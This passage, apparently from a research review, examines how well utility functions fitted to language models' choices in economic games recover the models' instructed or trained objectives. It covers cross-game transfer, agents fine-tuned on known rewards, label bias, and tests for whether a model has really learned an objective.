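| Inequality: −1/2 (wants more of it) | −0.27 | −0.34 |
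| Environment: 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Extreme instructions had clear effects, but the average estimates from the games were almost the same for instructed material weights of 1/3 and 1/2. The correlation between the four instructed weights and their average estimates is still 0.99, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this problem. A high correlation supports the claim that the method can distinguish a selfish persona from an altruistic one, but it doesn't show that an estimate of 0.47 means something different from 0.35.

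When an estimate departs from the instruction, either the model didn't follow the instruction exactly or the method measured its preferences badly. Estimates from a second game help distinguish these explanations. For inequality, estimates from one game usually predicted the estimates from another better than the instructions did. Random estimation error wouldn't repeat across games, so at least some departures seem to be consistent features of the models' behaviour. But a mistake in the shared utility function could also produce the same departure in several games.

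### How well the fits transferred

Abels and colleagues compared the transferred fits with a planner that is given the persona's instructed preferences and almost always picks the best action. The transferred fits predicted the chosen action at least as often as the planner in most comparisons, including every transfer to the shared-loss game. They were slightly less accurate than the planner in transfers to the shared-resource game for Qwen and from the shared-resource game to the public goods game for Muse.

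The transferred fits also had better log-likelihoods in every case, but as with the comparisons within games, this is mostly because the planner gives so little probability to any action except the one it rates most likely. Accuracy avoids that problem, and the ranked probability score largely avoids it by accounting for how far the predicted contributions are from the actual one. The ranked probability score also improved in every comparison. Results were mixed for total payoffs and environmental outcomes, and every transfer from the shared-resource game to the public goods game predicted these less accurately than the planner did.

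For all three models, fitting to the shared-loss game gave the best predictions of choices in each of the other two games. It may help that this game combines features of both, since contributing immediately lowers a player's payoff but can also prevent a loss for both players. An investigator who can use only one game for fitting might look for a similar mixture.

These results show that behaviour in one game helps predict behaviour in another, but they don't show how much of this is due to the preference estimates, because the noise and planning parameters were transferred too. A fairer comparison would be with a model that combines the instructed preferences with the noise and planning parameters from the first game. If the full transferred fit still predicted better, the improvement would be due to its preference estimates. A coin toss and a model fitted to the second game would give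 lower and upper reference points for predictive performance.

The transfer results are also averages over personas, and the persona's instructions were in the prompt for both games. A model told twice to protect the environment may trade off tokens and environmental points similarly both times without having any lasting objective of its own. Results from the control prompt are more relevant to whether the model has such an objective. With that prompt, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in all three games, but the environmental weight changed from game to game.

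Abels and colleagues list several limits besides the scripted partners. The games were short, and the utility function covered only money, inequality and the environment. They used one wording for each game and each persona, so the estimates might change if the prompts were reworded. They also call for tests on more language models and in longer interactions.

### Agents trained on known rewards

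When a model is trained on a known reward, we know what it was trained to do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Tennant and colleagues trained some Gemma 2 2B agents on their own payoff and others on the three moral rewards described earlier (total payoff, the penalty, and own payoff with the penalty). The partner copied the agent's previous move. The prompt always asked for the highest possible score, so the total-payoff and penalty rewards trained agents to do something the prompt didn't ask for.

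The selfish agents learned to defect nearly every time. Against a copying partner, this earns 1 point a round after the first, while steady cooperation earns 3. A selfish candidate that plans ahead would therefore wrongly predict cooperation. The agent's reward for each move was that round's payoff, so a candidate that considers one round at a time would correctly predict defection. An investigator who assumes the wrong kind of planning can get a poor fit even with the right reward.

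Tennant and colleagues then gave the two actions new labels and tested the agents on five games against an opponent who moved at random. The table shows the average total payoff from each action against this opponent.

| Game | Total if the agent cooperates | Total if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
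| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

The agent trained on total payoff cooperated almost every time in all five games. This greatly reduces the total in Defective Coordination, where each player gets 4 points if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent learned a bias towards cooperation because mutual cooperation was always best in the training game. Because the agent hardly ever defected, it also did as well on the penalty measure as the agent trained on the penalty.

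The penalty agent's behavior also didn't match its reward, which is the same for both actions after a defection. During training, the agent came to favor cooperation in general. In the tests, it mostly defected after a defection, though it almost never defected against a cooperator.

### Why the true reward could lose

Tennant and colleagues didn't fit likelihoods, so the following is an inference from their results. Suppose the total-payoff agent makes 100 choices in each of the five games. Half of its choices follow cooperation by the opponent and half follow defection, and it cooperates 98% of the time in both cases. Under the total-payoff candidate below, the opponent is equally likely to make either move.

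| Candidate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | −346.6 |
| Total payoff (the true training reward) | −317.4 |
| Penalty alone | −197.8 |
| Always cooperate, with one error rate | −49.0 |

The true reward scores only a little better than a coin toss. It needs a low precision because a higher one would give almost no probability to cooperation in Defective Coordination, but the low precision worsens its predictions in the other games. The penalty scores much better, although nobody trained this agent on it. Changing the beliefs in the total-payoff candidate, so that the opponent is expected to repeat its last move, lowers the candidate's score to about −338.

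Another objective could also fit better than the penalty on an agent trained with the penalty as its reward. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the agent cooperates in 98 of 100 choices after cooperation and defects in 80 of 100 after defection. The penalty alone predicts 50% after defection and has a log-likelihood of −79.1. Own payoff with the penalty can match both rates and reaches −59.8, a large enough improvement to win on AIC and BIC despite its extra parameter. If the agent instead cooperated 80% of the time after defection, total payoff would reach −69.3 and would also beat the penalty alone.

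Training theory offers one way to improve the candidate. Methods like the one used here usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. If training worked perfectly, the trained model's probabilities would be

P(*i*) ∝ P₀(*i*) × exp(reward of *i* / *c*)

where P₀ is the original model's probability and *c* is the strength of that penalty. When two actions have the same reward, the trained model keeps its original preference between them. An investigator who knows the original model's probabilities should therefore include them in the candidate, much like the pull towards a label. In this case they would be hard to measure, because Gemma 2 2B seldom gave a permitted answer before training.

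Some of what the agents learned had more to do with labels than with payoffs. The selfish agent learned to choose "action2", which meant defection in training. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation, and so looked highly moral. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish agents look more cooperative than the moral ones. New labels don't fully solve this, since an agent might treat "action3" as equivalent to "action1" because it has the lower number. Tests on new games therefore also need the earlier remedies for label and position bias.

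### Fitting agents with a known utility function

Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to models with a known objective. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with worked solutions, once for a selfish player and once for a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. They then collected the fine-tuned models' choices in the same 18 scenarios they had used for the original GPT-4o.

| Parameter | Selfish agent, true value | Selfish agent, fitted | *Homo moralis* agent, true value | *Homo moralis* agent, fitted |
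|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy, α | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt, β | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| *Homo moralis* weight, κ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Compared with the original GPT-4o, the guilt estimate fell in both agents, and κ rose most in the agent trained to have it. But an investigator who didn't know the training objectives would wrongly conclude that guilt is part of both agents' objectives, because both guilt estimates are more than 20 standard errors from the true value of zero. Those standard errors don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong or that an agent learned its objective imperfectly.

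The selfish agent's choices suggest that it learned imperfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected every time as second mover, as a selfish player should, but cooperated every time as first mover. Given its stated beliefs, cooperating first in the 90/45/15/10 game was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues think it may have cooperated because its training examples included many games in which cooperating first was the selfish choice.

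The agent was even less selfish in the two games it wasn't trained on. As trustee in the trust games, it returned money 55% of the time, although keeping everything always earned more. In the ultimatum game, it never accepted 15 points when rejecting them would have left it with 10. The fitted utility function doesn't explain this either, since an envy of −0.03 predicts that the agent would usually accept. An investigator who used only second-mover choices in the prisoner's dilemma would have concluded that the agent was perfectly selfish and made poor predictions for both other games.

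The *homo moralis* agent's results are mixed too. In the game with R = 45, where a *homo moralis* can favour defecting on a cooperator, the agent cooperated with cooperators only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original GPT-4o, so fine-tuning had made the model more sensitive to payoffs. But when R was 55, the agent always cooperated with cooperators, although a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5 and the agent's stated beliefs would favour defecting. A *homo moralis* should also always accept the 15-point ultimatum offer, but the agent accepted it only 2% of the time.

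### The fine-tuned agents outside the original games

Lu and colleagues also tried both agents on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. The selfish agent's average willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 out of 100 when it was travelling with a coworker and 20 when with a family member. The *homo moralis* agent's averages were 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish agent's drop as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But a selfish passenger should most want a car that always protects its passengers, and the selfish agent's average willingness to buy that car was about 1 with a coworker and 0 with a family member. The utility functions used in training were defined over points and have no term for a relative's life, so it isn't clear what choices either function should lead to here.

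A pricing experiment is a better test because we can put profits straight into the formulas. Two copies of an agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | *Homo moralis* agent |
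|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

If two selfish sellers play a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47. If they act as a monopoly, the best price is 1.93. The selfish agent's price of 1.48 under the undercutting prompt is close to the single-round equilibrium. Its higher price under the other prompt could also come from selfish play, because sellers who meet repeatedly can gain by keeping prices up.

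A *homo moralis* seller considers the profit it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. Two such sellers with κ = 0.5 should therefore charge about 1.71 in a single round, which is more than selfish sellers would charge. But the *homo moralis* agent charged less than the selfish agent under both prompts. Lu and colleagues describe its price of 1.44 as consistent with its Kantian preferences, which conflicts with the formula's prediction. The agent may have learned a general association between morality and low prices. Low prices would help customers, but the utility function behind its training data doesn't include customers' welfare.

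### A learned objective or a summary of behaviour

It is most plausible that a model has learned the winning objective when the same fitted parameters predict its choices in games with different rules. A fixed habit, such as copying the partner, would match those predictions in every new game only by coincidence. The successful transfers between games are some evidence for a learned objective, and so are the changes in GPT-4o's fitted parameters after training.

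Research outside games also offers some support. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. The recovered rewards predicted human judgements with up to 85% accuracy, and new models trained on them did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests. But before recovering the reward, the researchers paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original, which they couldn't have done without knowing that the training was about toxicity. They also found that different rewards could explain the same outputs.

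A reward that explains a model's outputs is easy to find. Li, Vu and colleagues prove in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) that ordinary fine-tuning on examples is a special case of inferring a reward from behaviour, so the fine-tuned model implicitly contains a reward for every token. This implicit reward is useful for further training, but a model fine-tuned to follow a fixed rule contains one too. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, finding a reward that fits a model's outputs isn't evidence that the model pursues it.

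The tests on models trained to known objectives suggest that a good fit in a few similar games is much weaker evidence of a learned objective than it appears. The total-payoff agent kept cooperating where this reduced the total, the selfish agent rejected money, and the *homo moralis* agent set prices in the wrong direction. Each training objective described the agent's choices well in some games and badly in others. These results don't rule out learned objectives, since the agents may have learned objectives different from those intended, or larger models may learn them more reliably.

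In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) make the related criticism that Tennant and colleagues trained and tested their agents in games too similar to each other to establish that the agents had learned a general principle. An and Du trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on moral dilemmas with written reasoning from a particular ethical theory, and its choices in unseen dilemmas moved towards that theory. The unseen dilemmas came from the same dataset, so this is better evidence of transfer to new cases than to new kinds of situation.

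If a model weighs the other player's payoff when it chooses, it should represent that payoff internally, and researchers can look for that representation in its activations. But a model can represent a number without using it. A stronger test is to alter the representation so that the other player's payoff appears larger or smaller, and check whether the model's choice changes by about as much as the fitted weight predicts. If the model applies a fixed rule instead, its choice shouldn't change.

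Written reasoning allows a similar experiment. The fine-tuning examples for GPT-4o included step-by-step payoff calculations, so an investigator could change one number in the agent's calculation and let the agent continue from there. If the new number favours a different action but the agent's choice stays the same, the calculation probably doesn't determine the choice.

The investigator can also fit the candidates to copies of the model saved during training, if developers kept them, to help separate explanations. If the weight on the other player's payoff rises at the same time in every game, including games absent from the training data, that would suggest the model learned something general about payoffs. If cooperation appears first under the training labels and spreads only to games with similar labels, the model more likely learned a response to the labels.
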